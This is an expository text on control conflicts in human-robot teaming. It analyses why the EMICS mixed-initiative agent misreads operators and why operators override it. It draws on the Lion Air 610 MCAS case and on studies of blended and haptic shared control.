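In the maze, the operator and the agent had no reason to disagree about where to go, because there was only one route to the goal and nothing to look at on the way. An operator who stopped the robot had usually turned to the cards, which is the situation EMICS was built for. The agent could therefore take over a stopped robot without interrupting the operator.

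Chiou and colleagues had tried to keep the search in the building equally simple by making the victim and the hazard sign visible from the middle of each area. Some operators drove up to the sign anyway, and others were still trying to get past the box when the agent took over.

This explanation is plausible, but the building also differed from the maze in having a real robot, weak WiFi, shiny surfaces and a different second task, any of which could have led to more takeovers. A later simulation suggests that conflicts can arise without these real-world problems. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, operators using EMICS had to search two areas for points of interest and reported an average of nine conflicts per trial.

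The agent also switched more often in the tasks that gave operators more reason to leave the route. It made one switch about every five minutes in the maze, one every 100 seconds in the building and one every 24 seconds in the simulated search. The trend is only rough because the tasks differed and had different groups of operators. A more direct test would use the same building and robot and change only whether operators were free to explore.

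## Why the agent misreads the operator

Operators in the Birmingham building often had good reasons to slow down, stop or leave the planned route, but EMICS had no information about those reasons. It compared the robot's speed with the planner's and treated a large gap as a sign that the driver should be replaced. Sometimes it was still using a goal that the operator had abandoned, and sometimes it had the right goal but could not detect what the operator was doing to reach it. At the unmapped box in the office entrance, the planner was at fault because its expected speed was higher than any driver could safely reach.

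### Sensible driving with a large error

Chiou and colleagues describe four situations in which an operator drives sensibly and the robot still makes poor progress. The first three happened during the search of the building. They give the fourth, the corner, only as an example to explain the problem.

| What the operator is doing | What EMICS measures | What EMICS infers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving up to a hazard sign to read the lettering | Little progress towards the middle of the office | The operator is failing to reach the goal |
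| Moving the robot to get better light on the sign | Little progress towards the middle of the office | The operator is failing to reach the goal |
| Squeezing past the unmapped box | Slow progress through an entrance that is clear on the map | The operator is driving badly |
| Backing out of a corner | The maximum error, with the robot in reverse | The driver is freeing the robot, so no switch |

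Operators saw the sign only through the robot's camera and had to report whether it stood for flammable material, radiation or a biological hazard. The experimenters had also promised an extra gift voucher to the best performers without saying how they would choose them. An operator who wanted to be sure of the answer therefore had good reason to spend a few seconds driving closer to the sign, even though the trip was not strictly necessary. EMICS measured only the driving, so those seconds lowered its assessment of the operator.

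The camera faces forward, so in poor light the operator has to move or turn the whole robot to change the view. EMICS ignores turning, and small adjustments bring the robot no closer to the middle of the office. The error may therefore rise while the operator is using the joystick, just as it would if nobody were driving.

At the box, the operator and the agent had the same aim of getting the robot through the entrance. The robot was slow because the gap was narrow, but EMICS took over anyway, and operators who had not finished the manoeuvre took control back.

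### A neglected robot and a stuck one

A robot stuck in a corner and a robot that nobody is driving both have the maximum error, 0.1 m/s, because neither is making progress. Measuring the error more accurately would therefore not distinguish them. If the agent takes over, it helps the neglected robot but interrupts an operator who is backing the stuck one out.

The reversing rule does separate them, because it also uses the direction of travel. A neglected robot doesn't back up by itself, so the rule is unlikely to protect one by mistake. But the rule covers few cases. When an operator frees the robot by turning it on the spot, the robot's forward speed is zero, just as it is when the operator is absent.

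Joystick activity would be another clue, though EMICS doesn't use it. Chiou and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical design, by Bruemmer and colleagues, that would judge operators partly by how often they give commands. Joystick activity would distinguish the operator in the corner from one who has turned away to mark the floor plan. It would also help an operator who is repositioning the robot for better light, but not one who has parked to read the sign, because that operator may not touch the joystick at all.

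### When the goal is out of date

In the building, operators often departed from the goal they had set because they wanted to explore or move more freely. EMICS kept calculating the correct route to the middle of the office. Better localisation or a faster planner would only have measured more precisely the progress towards a place the operator was not trying to reach.

The design assumes that whoever is driving will follow the planner's route fairly closely. This was a safe assumption in the maze, but in an office the operator could drive in any direction, and the goal became invalid once the operator decided to go somewhere else.

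*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* gives the example of an operator who switches to teleoperation to explore an area of interest. The agent can interpret this as a drop in performance. The operator has taken manual control because the old goal no longer applies, but EMICS still judges the driving against that goal. The same is true after an override, since an operator who has just taken control back from the agent probably isn't heading where the agent was going. The goal is therefore least reliable just after the operator takes control.

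Knowing the new goal would remove this error, which is why later switchers try to infer it.

### When the goal is right but the purpose is missing

An agent that knew the operator's goal could still misread the operator's actions. In the corner, the operator still wants to reach the same office but has to drive away from it first. In the office with weak WiFi, the operator stops to let the delayed video catch up. Chiou and colleagues call the information the agent lacks context, meaning the circumstances of an action and what the action is meant to improve. In the search, operators were trying to get a better look at something or to avoid an obstacle that was not on the map, while the agent was trying to follow a route between known points.

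EMICS also models only one reason why operators change the level of autonomy, which is that performance has already dropped. In their earlier work on human-initiative control, Chiou and colleagues identified this reason and two others. Operators may return to the level they like best, or they may respond to the situation, for example by taking manual control when noise appears in the sensor readings, before the software has run into trouble.

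An operator who expects the software to fail in a noisy stretch may take over early, while the error is still low. If the operator then drives slowly, EMICS can return control to the software in that same stretch.

The hierarchical framework paper attributes conflicts more generally to the agent's lack of information about the scene and about the operator's state and intent. Understanding the scene could help even without information about the operator. For example, a robot that recognised a hazard sign in its camera image would have some evidence that the operator had stopped in front of the sign for a reason.

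### When the planner ignores the obstacle

The planner's map does not include the box, so a large error can mean either that the driver is doing badly or that the place is difficult.

When the agent drives, its own navigation uses the laser scanner data, so it correctly slows down for the box. EMICS then treats the slowdown as poor performance by the agent.

Suppose the planner that sets the standard recommends the top speed of 0.4 m/s through the entrance. A driver would have to stay above about 0.33 m/s to avoid a switch, which is unrealistic in a gap where the agent moves very slowly or gets stuck. If the operator and the agent both drive through at 0.15 m/s, both have the maximum error. With the timings assumed for the override cycle at the hazard sign, EMICS would change the driver after 2.2 seconds, or 33 centimetres, and then every 5.4 seconds, or 81 centimetres. Switching cannot correct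 this error because the box is still in the entrance and missing from the map.

Adding the detected obstacles to the planner's map would make its recommended speed fall at the box too, so a careful driver would have a small error. But where shiny surfaces produce false readings, the planner would slow down for obstacles that do not exist. The error would then stay small while the agent moved very slowly, and EMICS would not detect that the operator, who can see on the camera that the way is clear, should be driving.

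### The two assumptions behind EMICS

EMICS assumes that the operator is willing to give up or receive control whenever it initiates a switch, and that whoever receives control can correct the drop in performance.

The first assumption fails at the hazard sign, where the operator wants to keep control until they have read the lettering. It can also fail when EMICS gives control to an operator who is busy with another task. Suppose the agent is driving while the operator marks the floor plan, and reflections from a shiny surface slow the robot down. EMICS gives control to the operator, but the experimenters have told the operator to put the floor plan first, so the robot stands still until the error has built up again and the agent takes over.

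The second assumption fails at the box because the agent that takes over faces the same narrow gap and is no better at getting through it. It fails less obviously at the sign. The operator has stopped there on purpose, so there is no drop in performance to correct. The agent can reduce the error by driving to the middle of the office, but that leaves the sign unread.

According to Chiou and colleagues, a conflict for control arises when one or both of these assumptions fail. That is a little too broad, because an override cycle also requires an operator who wants to keep control. The operator is more likely to want this when the second assumption fails, because there is little reason to hand the robot to an agent that will get stuck.

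According to Chiou and colleagues, the assumptions failed mainly because the operator and the agent were working to different standards of ideal performance. This explains why the assumptions tend to fail together. If the agent is optimizing for something the operator doesn't currently want, the operator will be reluctant to hand over control, and the agent's driving won't help.

### What a robot misses during manual control

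*Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) described a related problem long before EMICS, one that can arise when a person takes over a space robot for part of a task. When the person hands control back, the robot lacks information about how its surroundings have changed and which steps are complete. The person may have forgotten to secure a fastener that the robot's plan treats as secure. More commonly, they might leave a tool slightly off the angle expected in the robot's plan. Kortenkamp and colleagues use the name "context registration problem" for the difficulty of keeping the robot's information about the world and the task up to date.

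A solution developed at NASA's Johnson Space Center keeps the robot's monitoring functions running while the person is in control. In one example, set on a simulated space station, the robot has to load a light. The person decides to do the grasping by hand but commands the right arm instead of the left, and the right arm closes on a fire extinguisher. The robot's software is monitoring for a left-arm grasp, so it waits until the person notices the mistake and uses the correct arm. It also checks the right arm, in case the person has moved it, and records that this arm is holding the extinguisher. The robot can then put the extinguisher away when the person asks it to empty that arm.

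To save effort, the robot checks only the things that a manual action is likely to have affected, so designers have to predict what a person might change. Kortenkamp and colleagues therefore also wanted people to be able to update the robot's information at each change of level, in case something had changed that its sensors could not detect. The button that operators press to take control from EMICS does not let them do this.

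In the NASA group's first implementations, only the person could change the level of autonomy, so outdated information caused trouble only after the person had handed control back. EMICS, by contrast, uses outdated information to decide whether to take control away from an operator who is still driving.

### The repeated commands on Lion Air Flight 610

An override cycle can continue for a long time when the override leaves a false input in place, as it did on Lion Air Flight 610. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. MCAS was fixed automation, not an AI agent, so it had no destination and did not assess how well the pilots were flying.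 On this flight, it acted on a faulty sensor reading.

The official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that a replacement sensor on the left side of the aircraft had a 21-degree error. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and the false reading activated it once the pilots had retracted the flaps.

The pilots could interrupt MCAS and raise the nose again with a trim switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch also reset MCAS, according to a review of the aircraft by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). If the reading was still too high, MCAS issued another nose-down command five seconds later. In one cycle in KNKT's record, MCAS started to push the nose down at 23:26:45 UTC. The captain interrupted it after three seconds and trimmed the nose up for six. MCAS started again at 23:26:59, five seconds after the captain had stopped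 trimming.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes more than 20 automatic nose-down commands over six minutes. The crew countered all of them, but the last few only partly. KNKT's record lists 26 such commands between the time the flaps were last retracted and the end of the recording, or about one every 15 seconds.

The captain had controlled the altitude by trimming enough after each MCAS command. About a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take over, and the first officer's corrections were too small. The cycle was only part of the cause, as KNKT also points to the many simultaneous alerts, distracting radio calls and the lack of any information about MCAS in the crew's manuals and training.

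On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and ended the cycle by switching off the electric trim. According to the NTSB, the captain briefly switched it back on and the problem returned almost immediately. MCAS was still receiving the false sensor reading that triggered it.

The pilots' trim switch and the robot operator's button both reverse what the machine has just done without correcting the wrong information behind it. MCAS received a false measurement of the aircraft's angle to the air, while EMICS measured the robot's speed correctly but compared it with the speed needed to reach a place where the operator no longer wanted to go.

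Boeing's redesign of MCAS dealt with both the false input and the repetition. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software that compares the angle-of-attack sensors on the two sides of the aircraft. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. MCAS can also act only once each time the angle of attack gets too high. It resets only after the angle falls back below the threshold, and releasing the trim switch no longer resets it. The redesign also limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so the pilots can still control pitch with the control column alone.

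Boeing could add the comparison because the aircraft already had a second sensor measuring the same angle. EMICS has no second source for the operator's goal. It would have to infer the goal from the operator's actions or ask the operator.

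## Why the operator takes control back

When the AI agent took over beside a hazard sign in the Birmingham search, operators had an obvious reason to press the button and take control back, because they had not finished reading the sign. An agent with this information would have left them in control. But operators also change the level of autonomy out of habit or because they like to drive, so they may take control back even from an agent that is doing well.

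### Three reasons to switch

In *Human-initiative variable autonomy*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) studied how operators switch between levels of autonomy when only the operator can switch. The three reasons for switching (falling performance, context and a preferred level of autonomy) come from their analysis of the simulated-maze trials.

Any of these can make an operator override the agent. A more capable agent would give operators fewer reasons to take over because of poor performance, and a better-informed agent would interrupt them less often. Neither improvement would do much to prevent overrides by operators who prefer manual control.

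Operators sometimes switch control before anything has gone wrong. Chiou saw some operators hand the driving to the software because they expected the card task to begin, and others take the joystick because they expected the robot to get stuck. Such switches may be sensible, but the robot's progress up to that point doesn't explain them.

### Switching by habit

About three quarters of the operators in those trials switched fewer than 11 times, while a small group switched more than 16. The number of switches did not correlate significantly with completion time, so Chiou concluded that people often switch for reasons other than performance.

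The printed figures don't quite support this. The correlation is −.43, and with 23 people, a correlation beyond about ±.41 is normally significant. If the figure is right, frequent switchers finished somewhat sooner, and their extra switches may have helped. But the figure may be a misprint, since the thesis elsewhere labels a correlation of −.016 as significant.

The later trials, in which only EMICS could switch, provide better evidence. The robot finished sooner than under human initiative, with fewer than a third as many switches. Practice may explain the faster time, but the maze clearly did not require ten switches.

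How often a person switches also seems to be a fairly stable habit. In the maze, people's switch counts under human initiative correlated at .85 with their counts under mixed initiative seven months later, so the earlier counts account for about 72% of the variation in the later ones. With only 16 people, a few very frequent switchers could produce much of this correlation. Still, it suggests that operators kept their switching habits even after the agent could also take control.

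The preference for a particular level was less stable. The share of time a person spent in autonomy under human initiative correlated only .20 with their share under mixed initiative. With data from 15 people, a moderate link is still possible, but the results give little support to the idea that each operator has a fixed favourite level.

Habit makes individual overrides hard to interpret. The operator who switched 37 times did so about once every 11 seconds, if the trial was average in length. If an agent had been taking over during that trial, the operator would often have pressed the button within seconds of a takeover, even without objecting to it.

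### Operators who would rather drive

Operators may want control even when it makes their work harder. In the first maze experiment, operators rated autonomy as less demanding than human initiative, yet many told Chiou and colleagues that they strongly preferred human initiative, which was "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun" because they felt more involved.

The pilot tests for that experiment gave another sign of this. When asked to drive and do the card task in parallel as well as they could, some people ignored the cards and others answered at random so that they could concentrate on driving. The experimenters therefore told participants to put the cards first.

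Operators may take control back partly to regain a sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens through one's own actions. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports a study in which 24 people used an assistive robot that blended their commands with its own. The more autonomy the robot had, the weaker their sense of agency. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which users could adjust how much the robot helped. Even after trying the best-performing setting, they chose settings that performed worse.

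*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a robot-arm experiment in which one group of operators preferred no assistance and another preferred assistance that took safety constraints into account. Operators felt less in control when the assistance departed from what they intended. Both experiments used blended control, so they show what operators like about being in control but not how often they would press a button to regain it.

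### Trust and shared understanding

An operator who trusts the agent should have less reason to override it. Chiou and colleagues examined this in a 2021 study of trust, with the same 20 people (ten in each control mode) and the same five trials as the learning-effects experiment. After every trial, participants rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two statements measured trust in the robot, two self-trust, and two shared understanding, meaning whether the operator and the robot had each accurately perceived the other's intentions.

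| Average rating | Mixed initiative, trial 1 | Mixed initiative, trial 5 | Human initiative, trial 1 | Human initiative, trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| Self-trust | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.15 | 4.7 |
| Shared understanding | 4.15 | 4.8 | 4.25 | 4.7 |

All three ratings rose under both mixed initiative and human initiative, but the increases were statistically significant only under mixed initiative. This does not show that only mixed initiative builds trust. In the human-initiative group, ratings of self-trust and shared understanding varied more from person to person in the first trial, which made a change harder to detect.

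The result most relevant to overrides is that, under mixed initiative, operators who rated shared understanding higher made fewer switches themselves (a correlation of −.66) and finished sooner (−.72). Trust in the robot showed no such link. People may take control less often when they know what the agent is doing. But the cause could also run the other way, with operators rating shared understanding higher because the agent rarely interferes with them.

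With ten people, the true correlation with switching could be anywhere from close to zero to about −.9. Chiou and colleagues also compared three ratings with at least six measures of behaviour. That makes at least 18 comparisons, and about one in every 18 would reach significance by chance.

The study provides little evidence about conflict, because the agent took over so rarely that most operator switches cannot have been reactions to it. The questionnaire also did not separate trust in the agent's driving from trust in its decisions to take over. An operator may trust the agent to drive along a corridor and still think that it takes over at bad moments.

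Trust may recover slowly after such moments. Chiou and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators could choose between full autonomy and robot-assisted driving. After the robot became reliable again, operators waited longer to return to autonomy than they had waited to leave it. If the same holds for takeovers, a badly timed takeover could lead an operator to reject the next, even if it is useful.

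### Locus of control

Locus of control is a personality trait that describes how far people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. People with an internal locus attribute outcomes to their own efforts, while people with an external locus attribute them to luck, fate or powerful others. One might expect people with a strongly internal locus to resist an agent that takes over.

Two earlier studies of telepresence robots with shared control gave this idea some support. In Takayama and colleagues (2011), people with an internal locus of control took longer to complete an obstacle course than people with an external one. The robot's assistance also seemed to make those with a very internal locus perform worse, but that result was not statistically significant. In Acharya and colleagues (2018), people with a strongly internal locus issued the most commands, and a high share of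 these conflicted with the robot's. They still performed as well as people with an average locus.

Chiou and colleagues found no such pattern when control was switched. Locus of control did not correlate significantly with the number of operator switches in either mode, or with the time spent in autonomy. Its only significant correlation was with trust under human initiative (−.67), where people with a more internal locus trusted the robot less. Chiou and colleagues suggest that such people are reluctant to hand over responsibility, and so never learn what the robot can do. Under mixed initiative, they see the agent act without having to hand control to it themselves.

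The participants were too similar to settle whether locus of control has an effect. On a scale from 28 to 140, they all scored between 96 and 127. Sixteen counted as strongly internal, four as average and none as external. Chiou and colleagues expect professional robot operators to have a strongly internal locus as well, so external scorers may be rare among users of these systems.

### What practice changes

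Over the five trials, the number of switches under mixed initiative fell from 6.0 to 3.7. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* interprets this as a sign that operators learned to rely on the agent. The drop was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction.

When the agent's own switches are subtracted, however, operators under mixed initiative made about 4.7 switches in the first trial and 3.1 in the fifth. Operators under human initiative, who had no agent to rely on, made 4.7 and 3.0. Because both groups changed by nearly the same amount, practice with the robot and the maze is enough to explain the drop.

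The same numbers suggest that operators rarely took control back from the agent in this maze. If they had done so often, they would have made more switches than the human-initiative group. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and people varied widely, but it fits the earlier finding that the operator and the agent have little to disagree about when there is only one route.

Skilled operators can switch control more often than less experienced ones. The experienced experimenter who drove the same course switched five times under mixed initiative, more than the participants did in their last trial, but finished sooner. The experimenter also spent more time driving by hand, and the agent never took over. Skilled operators may avoid conflict by giving the agent no reason to intervene.

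Before the trials, participants had 20 to 25 minutes of training, which covered the basics of how EMICS decides to take over. They could practise until they completed a test course on time and without a collision. The training probably prevented some overrides caused by surprise. It would not have helped an operator who understood why the agent was taking over but still needed to finish reading a hazard sign.

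### An alarm without a reason

Operators knew from the alarm, the synthetic voice and the notice on the screen that the agent was driving, but not why it had taken over. By 2021 the alarm was the sound used in cockpits to warn pilots that the autopilot has disconnected and they have to fly. On the robot, it also played when the agent took over, so operators had to depend on the voice or the screen to learn who was driving.

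Chiou and colleagues suggested that giving the reason for a switch would make hand-offs smoother. Suppose the voice said that the robot had made no progress towards the middle of the office. The operator at the sign would learn that the agent was still using the old goal, and could set a new one instead of pressing the button repeatedly. An operator at the unmapped box would learn that the agent had detected only the slow speed and not its cause, and might rightly override it even faster. A good explanation should therefore help operators decide when to override, but it may not reduce the number of overrides.

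*Robot Health Indicator* (Ramesh, Englund and colleagues, 2023) tested one kind of explanation, a coloured bar like those in video games. The bar showed how much obstacles, rough ground or sensor noise were degrading the robot's performance, from green for healthy to red for likely to fail. Eight people each drove a simulated robot with and without the bar while comparing pairs of three-dimensional objects.

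With the bar, operators drove by hand for 65% of the time the robot was unhealthy, compared with 45% without it. They took the same time to finish, but their accuracy in the object task fell from 95% to 90%. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to having one more thing to watch on the screen. Driving by hand for longer would also have left operators less attention for the objects.

Here, more information led people to take control more often when the robot was doing badly. Only the operator could switch control, so there were no takeovers by the agent to override. In a mixed-initiative system, the bar would also explain only some of the agent's switches. A red bar could show why the agent is handing control to the operator, but a green bar would not show why the agent is taking control from an operator who has stopped at a sign. Even with this simple bar, three of the eight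 participants thought the colours sometimes did not match the robot's state, and one did not know what to do when the bar was amber.

People can also learn about an agent's weaknesses before they work with it. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) tested this in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, where the "terminator" is the person who can stop the agent and take over. The agent drove a simulated car well in three lanes of a highway and badly in the leftmost one. Each participant watched five recorded episodes. Some participants saw episodes that an algorithm had picked because another program could predict the agent's behaviour well from them, and the others saw a less informative set. Participants then compared pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over.

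Participants who had seen the more informative episodes chose better (n = 160, p = .02). The experiment compared good summaries with poor ones, so it does not show how either compares with no explanation. The participants also had time to think, and the car never took control from them.

Other designs let the operator feel what the robot is doing. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), the control handle for a two-armed robot gives a tactile cue when the software intervenes. The experiment compared kinds of assistance but did not test the cue separately. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a robot respond sluggishly when the operator steers away from the direction it has inferred and more readily when the operator steers toward it. They report better agreement between person and robot, but their robot blends its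 commands with the operator's and never takes over completely.

None of these four experiments tested whether operators override a takeover less often when they know the reason for it. A direct test would keep the takeovers the same, give the reason to only half of the operators, and record how often each group took control back and whether they were right to do so.

### When the operator is wrong

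Operators sometimes insist on driving when they should not. In the first maze experiment, Chiou and colleagues counted 2.4 collisions per trial under teleoperation, compared with about 0.6 under both autonomy and human initiative. Recordings showed that most of the teleoperation collisions happened during the card task, when operators were trying to drive and answer at the same time. An operator who takes control back from the agent during such a task exposes the robot to the same risk of collision.

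EMICS is poorly suited to detecting this because it measures only progress, not attention or risk, so it can score a reckless override better than a justified one. An operator who looks at the cards while pushing the joystick forward keeps the robot close to the planner's speed, and the error stays small until the robot hits a wall. The error is largest when an operator parks the robot safely to read a hazard sign.

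The button press looks the same whatever the operator's reason, and the result often doesn't show whether taking over helped. If the operator takes over at the unmapped box and squeezes through slowly, nobody can tell from the recording whether the agent would have got through sooner or become stuck.

Each side also has information that the other lacks. In the office with weak WiFi, the video is late, so an operator might take control to avoid an obstacle that the robot has already passed. The agent's laser readings would be more up to date. At the hazard sign, the operator can read lettering that the agent can't interpret. The agent registers both cases as the same event, a person taking control from a robot that was making good progress towards its goal.

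## Conflict when commands are blended instead of switched

An operator who disagrees with EMICS can press a button and drive alone. Under shared control, however, the agent keeps steering too. If it is heading for the wrong place, the operator has to steer against it, which usually leads to a standoff rather than a cycle of takeovers.

### Pushing against a wrong guess

Switched control is a special case of the blending rule,

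u = (1 − α) · u_h + α · u_r

in which the agent's weight α can only be 0 or 1. Here u_h is the operator's command and u_r the agent's.

Suppose the Birmingham robot blended commands with α = 0.5. The hazard sign is straight ahead, one metre beyond the middle of the office, but the agent has wrongly inferred that the operator wants to stop in the middle. For every metre the robot moves past that point, the agent commands 0.3 m/s back towards it. The operator pushes the joystick forward, and the robot advances until the two commands cancel.

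| Operator's command, towards the sign | Where the robot comes to rest | Agent's command, back towards the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.33 m past the middle | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.67 m past the middle | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m/s | 1 m past the middle, at the sign | 0.3 m/s |

Pushing the joystick harder gets the robot closer to the sign, but it also makes the agent correct more strongly. Once the robot is there, the operator has to hold the joystick at 0.3 m/s to keep it still while reading. If the operator lets go, the robot backs away at 0.15 m/s.

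The robot stands still when the operator's command opposes the agent's and is α/(1 − α) times as large. At α = 0.5 the two commands must be equal, but at α = 0.8 the operator's must be four times as large. Holding the robot at the sign would then take a command of 1.2 m/s, three times the robot's top speed. With the joystick fully forward, the operator's command is 0.4 m/s, and the robot would stop a third of a metre past the middle, short of the sign.

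### Why the commands settle instead of cycling

The standoff is stable because the agent's correction grows with the robot's distance from the agent's goal. If the robot moves forward of the resting point, the agent's command is stronger and pulls it back, and if it slips behind that point, the operator's command is stronger and moves it forward again. Under switched control, only one command reaches the wheels at a time, so the robot goes back and forth between the two goals instead of coming to rest.

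A standoff also does not appear in a log of takeovers, because neither the operator nor the agent takes over. The robot stops short of where the operator wants it, or gets there slowly.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, proved that an operator can almost always get a robot moving again when blended commands have brought it to a standstill. The robot stays stuck whatever the operator does in only two cases. In the first, the agent answers every possible command u with the opposite command, −k·u, and the agent's weight in the blend is exactly 1/(k + 1). In the second, the agent has full control and commands no movement. In the office, the operator can always get the robot moving by pulling the joystick back.

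But the theorem guarantees only that the robot moves, not that it makes progress. The robot that stops a third of a metre past the middle doesn't count as stuck under the theorem, even though the operator cannot drive it to the sign.

People can often work around an agent that pulls the wrong way. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, set up a robot arm in a public walkway and asked passers-by to pick up one of two cups of candy. The assistance pulled the arm towards three points around the cups instead of the cups themselves. When the user's and the assistance's commands were weighted equally, the 30 participants grasped a cup in 42 of 120 attempts (35%).

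Aronson and Short then adjusted the difficulty to each person's results. The 16 weakest participants got an agent with a weight of 0.2 and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The five strongest faced an agent with a weight of 0.8, four times the operator's, and still succeeded in 10 of 20. The arm also moved at half speed in the easier version and one and a half times as fast in the harder one, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the weight. The wrong goals surrounded the cups, so the agent may also sometimes have pulled the arm in a useful direction.

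Several participants steadied the arm above a cup before lowering it, at positions where the combined system came to rest. One said they didn't need to touch the joystick on the way down, so some resting points hold without a constant push.

The experiment also casts doubt on a common way for agents to infer goals, which is to compare the operator's commands with those a person would give without assistance. An operator compensating for a pull in the wrong direction may aim far to one side of the cup, and the agent could count that as evidence for yet another goal.

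### When the agent is aggressive and wrong

Dragan and Srinivasa call assistance aggressive if the agent takes a large share of control even when it is unsure of the operator's goal, and timid if its share stays small even when it is confident. They compared the two in a study with eight students, who controlled a robot arm by moving their own arms in front of a motion tracker.

Each task had two objects on the table, and the student had to grasp the farther one. In half the tasks, the experimenters gave the robot the correct target. In the others, the robot headed for the nearer object until the student's arm position was closer to the correct one. The timid version increased its share of control as its confidence grew but never took full control. The aggressive version took full control as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

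When the guess was wrong, the timid version was faster on both easy and hard tasks. When the guess was right, the two took about equally long on easy tasks, and the aggressive version was faster on hard ones for every student. Averaged over all tasks, the aggressive version took 19.4 seconds longer, but the experiment was designed so that half of its guesses were wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that the aggressive version would be faster overall if fewer than 16% of its guesses were wrong.

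Together, the two figures imply that an aggressive agent loses about 48 seconds when it is wrong and saves about 9 when it is right. With only eight people, the exact numbers mean little, but the imbalance is large. At these figures, even an agent that guesses correctly four times out of five would save time on average by being timid.

The students mostly preferred whichever version was faster. But on easy tasks where the robot guessed correctly, some preferred the timid version, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's motion without realizing that they were no longer in control, since they had no reason to notice as long as the guess was right.

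When the robot set off towards the wrong object, the students quickly moved against it. This lowered the agent's confidence in its guess, so its share of control fell and the robot followed the student again. Resistance here counts as evidence that the goal is wrong, unlike a button press in EMICS.

Aggressive assistance also makes that evidence worse. Students moved less precisely when the robot was doing most of the work, which made it harder for the agent to identify the right object. A later article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), lists this loop between the agent's prediction and the operator's behaviour among the open challenges for shared control.

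Operators can use the loop to their advantage by making their goal more obvious. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, trained four novices to exaggerate their movements to the left or right, depending on where the target was. The researchers scored the agent's predictions from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). The average score rose only from 0.19 to 0.27, partly because the robot's arm did not move like a human arm. It rose from 0.21 to 0.42 when four other novices used a simulated arm that did.

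### How blended control can still oscillate

Blending commands according to the agent's confidence lets an operator regain control, but it can also produce something close to an override cycle. When the operator pushes against a wrong guess by the agent, its confidence drops and the robot follows the operator. If the operator then relaxes while the robot is still near the wrong object, the agent's confidence can rise again and it resumes moving toward that object.

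A recent system shows how this could happen. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, calculate the agent's confidence in each possible goal as

c = 0.3 · (u_h · u_r) + 0.7 · e^(−d)

The first term measures how well the operator's command agrees with the agent's, and d is the robot's distance from the goal. When the robot is right beside a wrong object, d is close to zero, and confidence is 1.0 if the operator fully agrees with the agent and 0.4 if they directly oppose it. Confidence returns to 0.7 if they let go of the joystick. The agent's weight increases with confidence, so an operator who stops resisting gives control back to an agent that still has the wrong goal.

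Belsare and colleagues limit the agent's weight to 0.8 so that the operator always keeps some control. At that limit, if the operator and the agent command the same top speed in opposite directions, the robot still moves the agent's way at 60% of that speed. The operator can overrule the agent only because resistance lowers the agent's weight further.

Oscillation is most likely when the weight changes abruptly. An aggressive agent that takes charge above a confidence threshold behaves much like a switch, although the operator never presses a button. A sudden release also causes trouble. If the operator is holding the robot at the sign with a command of 0.3 m/s and the agent's weight suddenly drops from 0.5 to 0, the robot moves forward at 0.3 m/s and travels 30 centimetres in the second the operator needs to react. The operator then has to reverse, and delayed video would make the overshoot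 worse.

### Force conflicts in haptic shared control

In haptic shared control, the operator and the agent push on the same handle, and the robot follows the handle's position. The operator can feel which way the agent is pushing and can overrule it by pushing harder. If their intended paths differ, the operator has to work against the agent's force for as long as the disagreement lasts.

De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Trial-by-trial Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control*, tried to reduce such conflicts by moving the agent's path towards the operator's. Twelve people repeated the same movement with four kinds of guidance. The agent's path started as either the centreline of the course or the person's average unguided path, and it either stayed fixed or adapted after each round.

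Adaptation reduced conflicts with both starting paths. Using people's own paths without adaptation also reduced conflicts but did not eliminate them, because people changed their preferred path once they had guidance. A recording of how someone drives alone therefore does not perfectly predict how they will want to drive with an agent.

A master's thesis, *The Effect of Online Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control* (de Jonge, 2012), gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Participants steered an imaginary nuclear rod clockwise around a course with sharp corners, 20 rounds at a time. The guiding force was

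F = 100 N/m · e

where e is the distance between the agent's path and the position the handle would reach in 0.1 seconds. An operator who cut a corner by 10 millimetres therefore had to push against a force of 1 newton.

After each round, the software moved any point on the path that was at least 2.5 millimetres from the operator's:

new point = 0.2 · operator's position + 0.8 · old point

If the operator keeps cutting the corner by the same amount, the gap shrinks from 10 millimetres to 8, then to 6.4. After seven updates it is 2.1 millimetres, too small to trigger an eighth, and the force has fallen to about 0.2 newtons.

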